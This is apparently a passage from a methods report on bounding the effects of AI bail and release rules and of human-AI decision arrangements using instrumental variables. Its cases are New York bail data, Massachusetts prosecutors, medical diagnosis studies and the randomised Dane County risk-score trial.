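*Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* addresses the simpler question of how many defendants in the same courts would commit misconduct if judges released everyone. The data cover 595,186 cases, 310,588 with Black defendants and 284,598 with white defendants. Judges released 69.7% of the Black defendants and 76.5% of the white defendants. The analysis assumes only that the instrument is valid.

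| Misconduct rate | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Under the judges' actual decisions | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| If everyone were released, no instrument | 22.9% to 53.2% | 20.6% to 44.1% |
| If everyone were released, valid instrument | 32.3% to 43.5% | 28.1% to 39.2% |
| 95% confidence interval with the instrument | 29.2% to 49.1% | 23.4% to 41.9% |

The second row is the no-assumption range, which follows from the release rates. The instrument narrows that range by nearly two-thirds for Black defendants and by just over half for white defendants.

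It also supports the conclusion that a release policy would raise misconduct, which the no-assumption bounds could never do. Even at the low end of the confidence intervals, releasing everyone would raise the misconduct rate by 6.3 percentage points for Black defendants and 2.8 points for white defendants.

The ranges are less informative about how well the judges chose whom to detain. Among Black defendants, 32.9% of those released committed misconduct, and between 30.8% and 67.9% of those detained would have if released. Among white defendants, 26.9% of those released committed misconduct, and between 31.9% and 79.2% of those detained would have. The ratio R from the earlier sensitivity analysis, which compares the risk of detained people to that of released people, is therefore between 0.9 and 2.1 for Black defendants and between 1.2 and 2.9 for white defendants.

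The confidence intervals for detained people are wider still, from 20.9% to 86.3% for Black defendants and from 12.0% to 90.7% for white defendants. So even with nearly 600,000 cases, an analyst who assumes only a valid instrument can't rule out that detained defendants were safer, on average, than those released. That seems unlikely, but ruling it out requires a further assumption about how judges behave.

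These intervals also imply that at least 13.7% of the detained Black defendants and 9.3% of the detained white defendants were detained needlessly, because they would have stayed out of trouble if released. The estimated ranges put these minimums higher, at 32% and 21%.

The estimated ranges are narrower than the most lenient judge's interval. This may be because judges disagree about whom to release, but it could also be due to chance, so the confidence intervals are safer to rely on. These intervals leave out error from the adjustment for court and period, because the researchers had only summary figures for each judge. The omission probably matters little, since their standard errors were similar to the published ones when they used the same figures to repeat earlier calculations.

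A bigger concern is that the data count defendants as released whether they were freed without conditions or paid bail. Those who paid bail have an extra reason to return to court because they have money at stake. If a city released everyone without requiring bail, missed hearings could be more common than these ranges suggest.

### Extending the trend to a judge who releases everyone

In a 2022 study of racial discrimination in bail, the economists David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull had already estimated how much misconduct there would be if every defendant were released. Their method gives a single number by extrapolating from the judges in the data to an imaginary judge who releases everyone.

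1. For each judge, calculate the release rate and the misconduct rate among the people released.
2. Plot one against the other, with one point per judge, and fit a line or curve.
3. Extend it to a release rate of 100%.

The imaginary judge has no missing outcomes, so the misconduct rate at that point is the rate for all defendants.

In the strong version of the invented log, the strict official released 74.3% of the low-risk group, and 8.5% of those released offended. The lenient official released 97.1%, and 11.2% offended. A straight line through these two points reaches 11.5% at full release, which gives the AI rule an offence rate of 8.1%. In the weak version, the line reaches 13.3%, which gives the rule a rate of 9.3%. At that rate the rule appears better than the officials, but the bounds run from 6.6% to 14.6%. The extrapolation supports a conclusion only if the 40 people whom the lenient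 official detained fit the trend.

In New York, the gap is at least as large as in the weak version. The intersection of the judges' intervals is about 11 points wide and can't be wider than the narrowest interval. Every judge's interval is therefore at least about 11 points wide, which means that no judge in the analysis released more than about 89% of either group. The last 11 points of any extrapolation concern people whom no single judge's record covers.

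Arnold, Dobbie and Hull tried three ways of extending the trend. Linear extrapolation fits a straight line, quadratic extrapolation fits a curve, and local-linear extrapolation fits a straight line that depends mainly on the judges closest to full release. The table gives the results as *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* recalculates them, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

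| Method | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 40.0% (38.9% to 41.0%) | 33.5% (32.3% to 34.6%) |
| Quadratic | 42.8% (39.2% to 46.4%) | 36.2% (32.7% to 39.7%) |
| Local linear | 43.6% (39.1% to 48.1%) | 35.0% (31.0% to 38.9%) |
| Bounds, valid instrument only | 32.3% to 43.5% (29.2% to 49.1%) | 28.1% to 39.2% (23.4% to 41.9%) |

All but one of these estimates fall within the bounds, and the exception, 43.6%, is 0.1 percentage points above the upper bound. The bounds are a useful check on extrapolation because an estimate far outside them would mean that either the chosen curve or the instrument's assumptions were wrong.

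The linear method's interval for Black defendants is about two points wide, compared with 20 for the bounds. But it accounts only for chance variation and assumes the straight line is correct. The other two methods' estimates lie outside the linear method's interval in both groups, so the choice of curve creates more uncertainty than the interval shows.

The quadratic results are also sensitive to how the judges are weighted. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull's original estimates were 39.4% and 31.9%, which are 3.4 and 4.3 points lower than the recalculated ones. The recalculation weighted judges according to how many people each had released. The curve's bend is hard to estimate from the available points, and small changes in it matter more the further the analyst extends the curve.

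There is a reasonable case for extrapolating. With more than 150 judges, the trend is well estimated over the range the data cover, and risk probably doesn't change abruptly just beyond it. But suppose every judge recognises and detains a small group of people who are almost certain to abscond. Misconduct would then jump as the release rate approached 100%, and the log would contain no sign of it. Trying three smooth curves doesn't protect against this because all three assume there is no jump, whereas the bounds allow for one.

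The study mainly aimed to measure how much more often judges release white defendants than Black defendants who would behave the same way if released. The raw gap in release rates is 6.8 points. Adjusting for behavior requires knowing what each race's misconduct rate would be if every defendant were released, which is why the researchers needed the extrapolation. The three methods put the adjusted gap between 4.3 and 5.4 points. Without fitting a curve, a valid instrument puts it between 4.0 and 8.2 points, with a confidence interval from 1.0 to 9.6.

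Arnold, Dobbie and Hull also calculated cruder bounds from the overall figures, without comparing judges. These ran from −1 to 10 points, so they did not rule out zero disparity. Comparing judges was enough to establish that the disparity exists, without assuming that misconduct follows any particular curve.

### A rule that releases only some people

Releasing everyone is the limiting case of a decision rule, with π(X) = 1 for every defendant. For an AI rule that releases only some defendants, the same calculation applies within the group it would release, as in the invented log.

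The New York figures are not detailed enough for this because they give only each judge's overall rates for each race. The analyst needs individual records with every input the rule uses, to run the rule on each case and see how each judge treated the people the rule would release.

Suppose a rule would release 69.7% of Black defendants, as the judges did. Its overall misconduct rate would be lower than theirs if fewer than 32.9% of the people it released committed misconduct. If the most lenient judge released 95% of the rule's chosen group, and 20% of those released committed misconduct, the group's misconduct rate would be at most 19 + 5 = 24%, well below 32.9%. If that judge released only 85%, and again 20% of them committed misconduct, the upper bound would be 17 + 15 = 32%.

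The second result is much weaker than it looks. The average judge in the New York data handled about 1,900 Black defendants, so about 1,300 of them would be in the rule's group. The 32% figure would then have a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, which is larger than the gap.

A rule is therefore easiest to evaluate when it releases people whom at least one judge with many cases nearly always releases. Extrapolation is also safer for these people, because fewer outcomes are unobserved when a judge releases 95% of them than when a judge releases 85%. A rule that finds low-risk people whom every judge detains might be more valuable, but past decisions would contain little evidence for it.

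### Testing judges for predictable mistakes

An organisation might first want to know whether its staff make mistakes that a rule could correct. Ashesh Rambachan published a test for this in 2024 and applied it to the records that Kleinberg and colleagues had used.

The test assumes that a judge who predicts accurately has some limit on acceptable risk, releasing people below it and detaining people above it. Even if the judge uses private information to estimate each person's risk, the average risk must be at or below the limit among people released and at or above it among people detained.

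To see how a judge could fail, suppose one hears 100 defendants with clean records and releases 60, of whom 6 commit misconduct. A more lenient judge is assigned 100 similar defendants by lottery and releases 95, of whom 9 commit misconduct. Even if all 5 people the lenient judge detained would have committed misconduct, at most 9 + 5 = 14 people in either caseload would do so if released. The first judge released 6 of them, which leaves at most 8 among the 40 detained, or 20%.

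Suppose the first judge also releases some people who have often missed hearings, and 45% of them commit misconduct. The judge's limit would have to be at least 45% to explain the releases and at most 20% to explain the detentions. No limit satisfies both conditions, whatever the judge learned at the hearings.

The judge's decisions could still be defensible if people with clean records face more serious charges and the judge is deliberately stricter about those charges. The analyst therefore has to decide in advance which characteristics may legitimately change the limit, and compare only people who are alike in those respects. If the analyst allows every characteristic to change the limit, the test can't find any mistakes.

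Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York's judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The true share may be higher, because the test cannot detect mistakes small enough to fit within the bounds.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Rambachan also simulated replacing the judges with an algorithm that averaged two prediction models. Replacing only the decisions where judges made systematic mistakes was better than leaving every decision to the judges. When the algorithm replaced every decision, the result depended on how the policymaker weighed misconduct against detention.

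This conclusion is narrower than the one Kleinberg and colleagues reached, but it relies on weaker assumptions about what judges want. It also suggests using an AI rule more cautiously, to change only the kinds of decision that the evidence shows to be wrong. Proof that judges make mistakes doesn't show that a particular rule would avoid them, so the organisation would still have to calculate bounds on the rule's value.

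### Heart attacks and chest X-rays

Emergency patients rarely choose which doctor is on shift, although hospitals don't assign them at random. Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer used this lack of choice in *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), a study of how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack. They trained a model to predict from each patient's record whether a test would be worthwhile, and looked for cases where the doctors' decisions didn't match its predictions.

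They found both over-testing and under-testing. Doctors tested many patients whom the model rated as low-risk, and these patients seldom benefited. The evidence of over-testing is relatively secure because the results of those tests are on record, so a hospital can count how many useful results it would have lost by testing fewer patients. This is similar to evaluating a release rule that only detains more people.

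Doctors also left many high-risk patients untested. These patients have no test results, and the doctors might have noticed something reassuring that nobody wrote down. Mullainathan and Obermeyer checked this in two ways. First, they found that many of the untested patients went on to have serious heart problems or die, which we would not expect if the doctors had good reasons for not testing them. Second, they compared shifts that tested more patients with shifts that tested fewer. High-risk patients who happened to arrive during the shifts that tested more were less likely to die, but patients as a whole did not clearly benefit from the extra testing.

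The second check is stronger because it doesn't depend on guessing why doctors skipped a test. It still assumes that shifts that test more don't also give better care in other ways, and it measures the benefit only for patients whose testing depended on who was working. The benefit of testing everyone the model flags could be larger or smaller, since that group includes people whom no shift would have tested.

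Diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays is closer to deciding bail. David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu studied radiologists' diagnoses and counted a failure when a patient sent away without a diagnosis later showed signs of the disease. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* points out that this outcome is zero by definition for anyone the radiologist diagnosed, just as a missed hearing is for anyone in jail. If X-rays are randomly assigned to radiologists, each radiologist's caseload gives an interval for the share of patients who have pneumonia. The lower end is the share whose pneumonia the radiologist missed, and the upper end adds the share the radiologist diagnosed.

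Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases. If they had all ranked patients in the same order, those who diagnosed more people would have missed fewer. The radiologists evidently differ in skill as well as caution, which violates IV monotonicity but not the assumptions behind the intersection bounds. A hospital comparing an AI rule with its radiologists should therefore use the bounds rather than a method that assumes they differ only in caution.

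### Experiments in which the answer is known

None of these studies can show whether a decision based on the bounds would have turned out well, because the missing outcomes remain unknown. The loan experiments by Chen and colleagues can show this because the researchers knew the repayment outcomes they had hidden.

Their method uses the bounds to train a classifier as well as to evaluate one. Suppose the instrument bounds the default rate for one kind of applicant between 35% and 75%. If the true rate is 35%, predicting default is wrong 65% of the time, 30 points more than predicting repayment. If it is 75%, predicting repayment is wrong 75% of the time, 50 points more than predicting default. The method therefore predicts default, because the most error this could add is 30 points, compared with 50 for predicting repayment.

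The accuracy of these classifiers in the experiments is encouraging for banks with many loan officers. However, the simulated officers received applicants at random and influenced only the decision to lend, so the instrument was valid by design. At a real bank, one branch may attract riskier customers than another, and the experiments don't show how the method would perform in that case.

Chen and colleagues also mention a study of immigration detention by Dimitris Bertsimas and Mohammad Fazel-Zarandi. Detainees were sent more or less at random to prisons with different release rates, so the prisons served the same purpose in the analysis as judges.

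### When an instrument was enough

In New York, the instrument showed that judges treat Black and white defendants differently even when the defendants would behave the same way, that releasing everyone would raise misconduct, and that at least a fifth of judges make predictable mistakes. Wide bounds could settle these yes-or-no questions because each true value was far enough from the threshold that the whole range fell on one side.

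The size of an effect was harder to determine. Releasing everyone would raise misconduct among Black defendants by between 9.4 and 20.6 points, before accounting for sampling error. A city that would accept an increase of 10 points but not 20 could not use this range to decide whether to release everyone.

The benefit of an AI rule is likely to be smaller than that. Cutting the 22.9% misconduct rate by a quarter, roughly the largest gain that Kleinberg and colleagues simulated, would lower it by less than 6 points. The range for full release is 11 points wide, and its confidence interval is 20 points wide. An analyst would need a much narrower range to prove an improvement of 6 points.

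Studies of courts without an instrument need stronger assumptions. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges in Virginia had always followed a risk tool's sentencing recommendations. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the simulation showed shorter sentences, fewer people going to prison and slightly more reoffending. But it assumed ignorability given the risk score, so it understates the increase in reoffending if judges had good private reasons for imprisoning people.

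Even a valid instrument provides little information about a policy that lets officials choose whom it affects. If strict judges in New York had to release more people, or strict prosecutors in Massachusetts had to drop more cases, they could pick people whom none of their colleagues had treated leniently. A valid instrument alone does not bound how those people would behave.

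## When people keep the final say

Many organisations use AI to advise people but leave the final decision to them, and the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. This arrangement is harder to evaluate than an AI rule that decides alone, because nobody knows what people will decide once they have the AI's advice, and nobody can make them decide old cases afresh to find out.

When officials decide with the AI rule's advice, the offence rate can be lower or higher than both their own rate and the rule's. Suppose that, in the invented log, advice only ever moves officials towards the rule's recommendation, and that it might change any of the 200 decisions on which they and the rule disagree. At best, officials would newly detain the 40 of these people who offended and newly release only people who would not offend, and the offence rate would fall from 10% to 6%. At worst, they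 would ignore the advice about those 40 and accept every recommendation to release. With the strong instrument, up to 36 of the 100 newly released people would offend, so the rate could reach 13.6%. If the rule decided alone, the rate would be between 7.6% and 9.6%.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) found that, on average across experiments, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. AI has improved a great deal since those experiments, so the averages may have changed, but an organisation still can't assume that the combination will do at least as well as the better of the two alone.

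*Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* writes each decision as D(z, a), where z is the decision-maker and a is 1 if the new policy is in force and 0 if it is not. The log contains only decisions made with a = 0. The value of the new policy is:

V = E[Y(D(Z, 1))]

If an AI rule decides alone, D(z, 1) equals π(X) whichever official has the case, and the only unknowns are outcomes. If officials keep the final say, the analyst also doesn't know whom they would release.

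### Policy invariance

A quota is a simpler policy than AI advice. In the strong version of the invented log, the lenient official released 340 of 350 low-risk defendants and the strict official released 260 of 350. If the court required the strict official to release 340 as well, and the official still released the original 260, the effect on offending would depend on which 80 of the 90 detained defendants the official chose to release.

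Policy invariance is the assumption that all officials rank defendants in the same order, and that the new policy doesn't change this order. It only moves the cut-off:

D(z, a) = 1 if U ≤ α_z + β_z · a, and 0 otherwise

U is the defendant's position in the shared ranking, α_z is official z's current cut-off, and β_z is how far the policy raises it. IV monotonicity requires a shared ranking under current practice, and policy invariance requires that ranking to stay the same after the policy takes effect.

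Under this assumption, the strict official would release the same kinds of people as the lenient one. The lenient official's caseload had 38 offences and the strict official's had 22, so the quota would add 16 offences and raise the court's offence rate from 10% to 11.6%. The answer is a single number because the outcomes at the new cut-off are already in the lenient official's record.

Without policy invariance, the strict official could add any 80 of the 90 to those released. The instrument implies that between 16 and 26 of the 90 would offend if released. As few as 6 of the 80 would offend if the 10 who stay in detention were all would-be offenders, and as many as 26 if none of the 10 were. The offence rate would be between 10.6% and 12.6%. IV monotonicity would not narrow this range, because it does not restrict whom the strict official would release next.

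Policy invariance is often implausible. It implies IV monotonicity, so tests that reject IV monotonicity also reject policy invariance. It is especially implausible for AI advice, which is supposed to change how officials rank people. For example, an official who learns that a polite defendant has a high predicted risk may rank that person lower.

### Limiting disagreement

A weaker assumption is that officials may disagree, but not too often. For two officials z and z′, and policies a and a′ under which z releases at least as many people as z′, the limit is:

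P(D(z, a) = 0 | D(z′, a′) = 1) ≤ δ

In words, z would detain at most a share δ of the people whom z′ would release. Setting δ to zero gives policy invariance. Suppose that, under the quota, the strict official would still detain at most 5 of the 340 people whom the lenient official would release. Then δ is about 1.5%.

| Assumption about the strict official | Offenders among the 80 newly released | Court's offence rate |
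|---|---|---|
| Policy invariance | 16 | 11.6% |
| Disagrees about at most 5 of the 340 | 11 to 21 | 11.1% to 12.1% |
| No limit on disagreement | 6 to 26 | 10.6% to 12.6% |

To see where the middle row comes from, let x be the number of would-be offenders the strict official would release under the quota. The lenient official releases 38 would-be offenders and 302 harmless people. The two can't agree on releasing more would-be offenders than the smaller of 38 and x, or more harmless people than the smaller of 302 and 340 − x. They have to agree on at least 335 people in total, so:

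min(38, x) + min(302, 340 − x) ≥ 335

This holds when x is between 33 and 43. Subtracting the 22 offenders the strict official already releases leaves 11 to 21.

With many judges, a linear program does the same calculation. Its unknowns are the shares of each judge's defendants, grouped by whether they would offend, whether the judge releases them now, and whether the judge would release them under the new policy. These shares must match the judge's record and the quota, and the share of would-be offenders must be the same for every judge. The program finds the highest and lowest possible values of the policy.

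The inequality above limits disagreement without requiring a list of how every pair of judges would treat every defendant. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* proves that if the shares satisfy the inequality, some pattern of decisions fits both the shares and the limit, as long as everyone released now would still be released. A minimum isn't linear, so the program replaces each minimum with a new variable that can't exceed either of the two numbers.

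### Choosing the limit from panels of judges

The log can't show how often two judges would disagree about the same defendant, because only one of them decides each case. Data from panels of judges can show this, and the economist Henrik Sigstad collected such data from the São Paulo Appeal Court in Brazil, where at least three judges rule on each criminal case.

An analyst can't apply the panels' disagreement rate to another court, because the rate depends on how lenient the judges are. Two judges who each release 99% of defendants can disagree about at most 2% of them, while two who each release half could disagree about all of them.

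*Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* uses a model in which each judge forms an impression of the defendant and releases the defendant if that impression is above a cut-off. The impressions follow a normal distribution, and the panel data determine how closely two judges' impressions match. The correlation between a judge in the most lenient tenth and a stricter one is 0.989. With cut-offs set to match New York's release rates under a quota, the model implies that the stricter judge would detain 2.5% of the Black defendants and 2.1% of the white defendants whom the lenient judge would release.

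These limits are tight, but it is debatable whether they suit New York. The model assumes that judges on a panel rule as they would alone. If panel members influence one another, the data understate how much they would disagree alone. Bail judges also do different work from appeal judges, and the quota might change how they choose. A hospital could get a closer match by asking several of its own doctors to assess the same cases, as some researchers have done with radiologists and X-rays.

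### A release quota in New York

The New York bail records that gave bounds for universal release can also be used to study a quota that would require the strictest 90% of judges to match the release rate of the most lenient 10%. The quota would raise the overall release rate from 69.7% to 80.2% for Black defendants and from 76.5% to 83.2% for white defendants.

The table gives the estimated increase in the misconduct rate, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

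| Assumption, in addition to a valid instrument | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 10.5 (0 to 10.7) | 0 to 6.7 (0 to 6.9) |
| Newly released people are in the middle for risk | 3.4 to 7.0 (1.8 to 10.7) | 1.8 to 5.2 (0.7 to 6.9) |
| Calibrated limit on disagreement | 4.7 to 6.1 (2.8 to 7.9) | 2.4 to 5.1 (1.2 to 5.9) |
| Both | 4.9 to 5.9 (2.8 to 7.9) | 2.5 to 5.0 (1.2 to 5.9) |

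The quota would release another 10.5% of Black defendants. The most lenient judges still detain nearly 20%, so the newly released people could all be people whom no judge now releases. With a valid instrument alone, their misconduct rate could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

The second row is based on the assumption that, on average, newly released people are at least as risky as those already released and no riskier than those still detained. This is reasonable if judges are at all good at predicting misconduct, which is their job under the law.

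The limit on disagreement narrows the range much more. It implies that between 44.9% and 58.0% of newly released Black defendants would commit misconduct, compared with 32.9% of those whom judges already release. But the confidence interval runs from 26.3% to 76.7%, so the newly released could still have the lower rate. The interval also takes the 2.5% limit as known, so it doesn't reflect any doubt about using Brazilian panels to set that limit.

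A different policy with the same release rates is much easier to evaluate. If the court sent every case to the most lenient 10% of judges, misconduct among Black defendants would rise by 5.6 points, with a confidence interval from 5.2 to 6.1. This estimate doesn't require a limit on disagreement, because those judges' records show what happens when they decide the cases of a random sample of defendants. It doesn't require exclusion either, since anything else these judges do would also apply to their new cases. It does assume that they would decide the same way with many times as many cases.

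### Dropping more prosecutions in Massachusetts

Prosecutors in Suffolk County, Massachusetts, decide whether to drop cases after a defendant's first hearing. Amanda Agan, Jennifer Doleac and Anna Harvey studied 67,060 nonviolent misdemeanour cases from 2004 to 2008. They concluded that if all prosecutors acted more like the most lenient ones, fewer defendants would face a new criminal complaint within two years.

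*Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* tests this conclusion with another quota, under which the strictest 90% of prosecutors would have to drop cases as often as the most lenient 10%. This would raise the share of dropped cases from 20.4% to 29.4%. People can face new complaints whether or not the first case goes ahead, so both potential outcomes are unknown. If we assume only that the instrument is valid, the quota could lower or raise the complaint rate by up to 9 points.

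If dropping a case had the same effect on everyone, the quota would lower the rate by 2.6 points. Sending all cases to the lenient prosecutors would lower it by 1.7 points, with a confidence interval from 0.1 to 3.3. But the quota lets strict prosecutors choose which extra cases to drop, and there is good evidence that they would choose differently from the lenient ones. A test rejected IV monotonicity in three of the nine courts.

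There are no panels of prosecutors to measure this disagreement, so the researchers bounded its consequences. The complaint rate was 1.9 points lower for defendants who had lenient prosecutors, and the researchers assumed that the gap between the two groups of prosecutors would be no larger under the quota. Under this assumption, the effect is between a fall of 3.4 points and no change, with a confidence interval from a fall of 5.3 points to a rise of 1.9.

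The upper end of the range is zero because the analysis assumes the gap doesn't grow, so it should not count as a finding. The lenient prosecutors' decisions don't change, so under this assumption the strict prosecutors' complaint rate can't rise. Whether to accept that the quota does no harm therefore depends on whether the assumption is believable.

If dropping a case could help some people and harm others as much as possible, strict prosecutors can disagree about at most 3.2% of the cases that lenient ones would drop. That requires a correlation of 0.998, which is closer agreement than among the Brazilian judges. If the average effect differs by at most 58 points between the cases that only lenient prosecutors would drop and those that only strict ones would, the limit rises to 11.2%, with a correlation of 0.972. This is more plausible, but it requires a second assumption that the data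 can't confirm.

### Randomising who sees the advice

An organisation can run a small trial to measure how its staff respond to the AI's advice. It shows the AI's recommendation in some cases, chosen at random, and withholds it in the others. Staff still make every decision, so the trial is possible even where the law doesn't allow an algorithm to decide.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the same trial behind the earlier comparison of a risk score with a judge. The score uses a defendant's age and criminal history, but not race or gender. Court staff calculated it for every case and gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk assigned the numbers in order, so prosecutors could not choose which cases' scores the judge would see.

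The judge also had information that the score did not use. A police officer's sworn statement described the incident, and the defence lawyer sometimes mentioned the defendant's job, family and time in the area. An analyst with only the score's inputs therefore has good reason to worry about hidden factors.

Randomising the advice creates an instrument. Let Z be 1 if the judge saw the score and 0 otherwise. Z is unrelated to the hidden factors because it depends only on the case number. Exclusion holds if showing the judge the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision, which is likely if defendants don't know whether the judge saw it. It would fail if the judge told some defendants their scores and this changed how they behaved. Relevance requires that showing the score changes some decisions.

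Even with random assignment, a judge who sees hundreds of scores may start to weigh the factors behind the score in every case, which would make the two groups look too similar. To reduce the risk that one case influences another, the researchers used only each defendant's first arrest in the study.

We can't calculate the judge's accuracy in either group from the log, but we can calculate the difference in accuracy between the groups. The table gives Imai and colleagues' counts of new crimes.

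| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Released without bail, new crime | 211 | 202 |
| Released without bail, no new crime | 494 | 503 |
| Bail set | 238 | 243 |

Call a defendant harmless if they would commit no new crime after release without bail. Random assignment gives both groups the same share of harmless people, apart from chance. If the judge releases more of them in one group, the judge must set bail needlessly for fewer of them in that group:

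P(bail, harmless | Z = 1) − P(bail, harmless | Z = 0) = P(released, harmless | Z = 0) − P(released, harmless | Z = 1)

The log contains every quantity on the right-hand side. The judge released harmless people in 52.4% of cases without the score and 53.1% with it, so needless bail fell by 0.7 points. Releases followed by a new crime fell by just over one point. The judge's error rate was therefore about 1.7 points lower with the score, but a simple 95% confidence interval runs from 9 points lower to 5.5 points higher.

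Ben-Michael and colleagues, who developed this method, applied it to a slightly updated version of the data and adjusted for defendants' characteristics. They also found no significant effect on the judge's accuracy, either overall or by race or gender. The score influenced the judge, whose decisions matched its recommendation in 75.5% of the cases where the judge saw it and 70% of the cases where the judge didn't. But the changes largely offset each other, and the judge released 705 people in each group.

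Earlier studies compared courts before and after reforms that included the same score, and their results conflict. According to Ben-Michael and colleagues, release without bail rose by 20 points in one study and 11 in another, with no matching change in missed court dates or new crime. A third study found that missed court dates and crime fell. Such comparisons can't separate the effect of the score from the effects of everything else that changed at the same time.

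### Bounding the AI alone from the same trial

The trial also helps show how well the score would have done alone, even though no algorithm decided any defendant's case. The two groups can be used like two officials in the intersection bounds, here to bound how many of the people the score would release would go on to commit a crime.

Let D be 1 for release without bail, π(X) the score's recommendation, and ℓ the cost of needless bail compared with a new crime. The bounds on the score's average loss minus the judge's have width:

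(1 + ℓ) · [P(π(X) = 1) − max over z of P(Y = 1, D = 1, π(X) = 1 | z) − max over z of P(Y = 0, D = 1, π(X) = 1 | z)]

The expression in square brackets is the share of people whom the score would release and whose outcomes remain unknown after combining the two groups. Without the score, the judge set bail for 89 of the 599 people whom the score would have released. With the score, the judge set bail for 70 of 613 such people. If both mistakes count equally, the width is 18.9 points using the first group alone and at most about 14.8 points using both. Showing a judge the score can therefore help researchers evaluate it, because they can record the outcome of each extra person released on its recommendation.

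Ben-Michael and colleagues found that, for new crime in general as for violent crime, the score alone would set bail needlessly for significantly more people than the judge did. They compared the two while counting needless bail as anywhere from 0.01 to 100 times as bad as a new crime. The judge was clearly better at ratios of 1.78 and above, and the comparison was inconclusive at lower ratios. For white defendants and for women, the results were inconclusive throughout.

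The same trial can test any other AI rule that uses the recorded information, including one that didn't exist when the trial began. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the score's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to recommend bail or release. It too would have set unnecessary bail much more often than the judge. Llama 3 is far behind current models, and it didn't have the police statement or anything said at the hearing, so this result is weak evidence of what a current model could do with the full case file.

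The results are also provisional. They cover about 40% of the cases in the trial, from one county.

### Dividing cases between people and AI

Officials may use hidden factors well in some kinds of case and badly in others. An organisation could then let the AI rule decide some cases and leave the rest to people. Ben-Michael and colleagues propose a cautious way to divide them. Let h(X) be 1 if the AI decides a case and 0 if a person does, and let U(X) be the upper bound on how much worse the AI could be for that kind of case. The method chooses h to minimise:

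E[h(X) · U(X)]

If h can be any function of X, the AI gets a case only when U(X) is below zero, which means the AI does better than the human even in the worst case.

In the invented log with the strong instrument, the AI rule would release the 100 low-risk people whom officials detained, of whom 16 to 36 would offend. In this group, it would therefore make 28 to 68 more correct decisions than the officials. In the high-risk group, it would detain the 100 people whom officials released, 60 of whom did not offend, so it would make 20 fewer correct decisions than the officials.

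The method gives the low-risk cases to the AI rule and leaves the high-risk cases to the officials. Together they would make between 28 and 68 more correct decisions per 1,000 than the officials alone, compared with 8 to 48 more if the AI rule decided every case. They would also release 800 people instead of 700, and the offence rate would be between 11.6% and 13.6%. A court that considers an offence much worse than a needless detention might reject this arrangement even though it is more accurate.

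The officials' private information about low-risk defendants was useful, but they acted on it too often. Letting officials overrule the AI for a specific reason, such as a threat to a witness, might be better still. In Wisconsin, though, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no clear evidence that seeing the score made the judge better at choosing when to go against it.

They also used the trial to work out when to show judges the score and when judges should follow it. Both were recommended only for defendants with fairly high scores for missing court and for new crime, plus a warning flag for violence. The gains were small. Showing the score only in those cases would reduce the mistake rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing it. Following it only in the recommended cases would lower the worst-case mistake rate by 0.4 percentage points compared with never following it.

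These calculations assume that officials would treat their remaining cases as they do now. An official who no longer hears low-risk cases might start to see the least risky of the remaining defendants as safe and release more of them, or might make better decisions with more time for each hearing. A court could test this by dividing cases this way on randomly chosen days and comparing officials' decisions in high-risk cases on those days with their decisions in such cases on other days.

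## Deciding whether to deploy

With the strong instrument, replacing the officials with the AI rule would lower the offence rate by between 0.4 and 2.4 percentage points. If the court trusts the instrument, has enough logged decisions to keep sampling error small, and cares only about offences, it should use the rule, because even the smallest effect in this range is an improvement.

Without an instrument, the benefit is between −6 and +4 points. The weak instrument narrows this to between −4.6 and +3.4. A negative benefit means more offences. Both ranges include zero, so the court can't tell which option is better, and a larger log would not help. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) calls this situation "choice under ambiguity", as distinct from "choice under uncertainty", where enough data would identify the better option.

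Decision theorists begin by discarding dominated options, those for which some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. That step eliminates nothing here, because the rule is better than the officials if fewer than 40 of the 100 people released only under the rule would offend, and worse if more than 40 would. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, study procedures for turning a sample into a decision and find that none dominates any other when the range can include zero. Even a procedure that adopts the rule only when the evidence for it looks bad is not dominated.

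### Four criteria

The table shows the results of applying four criteria to the three ranges. Minimax regret appears twice because its result depends on whether the court can divide cases between the rule and the officials.

| Criterion | No instrument (−6 to +4) | Weak instrument (−4.6 to +3.4) | Strong instrument (+0.4 to +2.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the status quo unless improvement is certain | Officials | Officials | AI rule |
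| Maximin | Officials | Officials | AI rule |
| Minimax regret, all or nothing | Officials | Officials | AI rule |
| Minimax regret, cases can be divided | 40% to the AI rule | 42.5% to the AI rule | 100% to the AI rule |
| Bayesian averaging, every value equally likely | Officials | Officials | AI rule |

**Keeping the status quo unless improvement is certain** is the easiest criterion to explain to the public. The officials' record is known, and a court may feel more responsible for harm from a change it made than for harm from leaving things alone. But the criterion doesn't account for the size of the possible gain, so a court using it would reject a rule whose benefit was bounded between −0.1 and +9.9 points.

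Manski makes a similar complaint about medical trials, where doctors often keep the existing treatment unless a new one passes a hypothesis test. By convention, these tests allow a 5% chance of wrongly adopting the new treatment and a 10–20% chance of wrongly rejecting it. The theory of testing does not justify this difference, and the test takes no account of how much patients lose from each mistake.

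**Maximin** chooses the option with the best worst case. Without an instrument, the rule's worst case is an offence rate of 16%, and the officials' rate is known to be 10%, so maximin keeps the officials. Maximin always agrees with the first criterion when the current practice has a known value.

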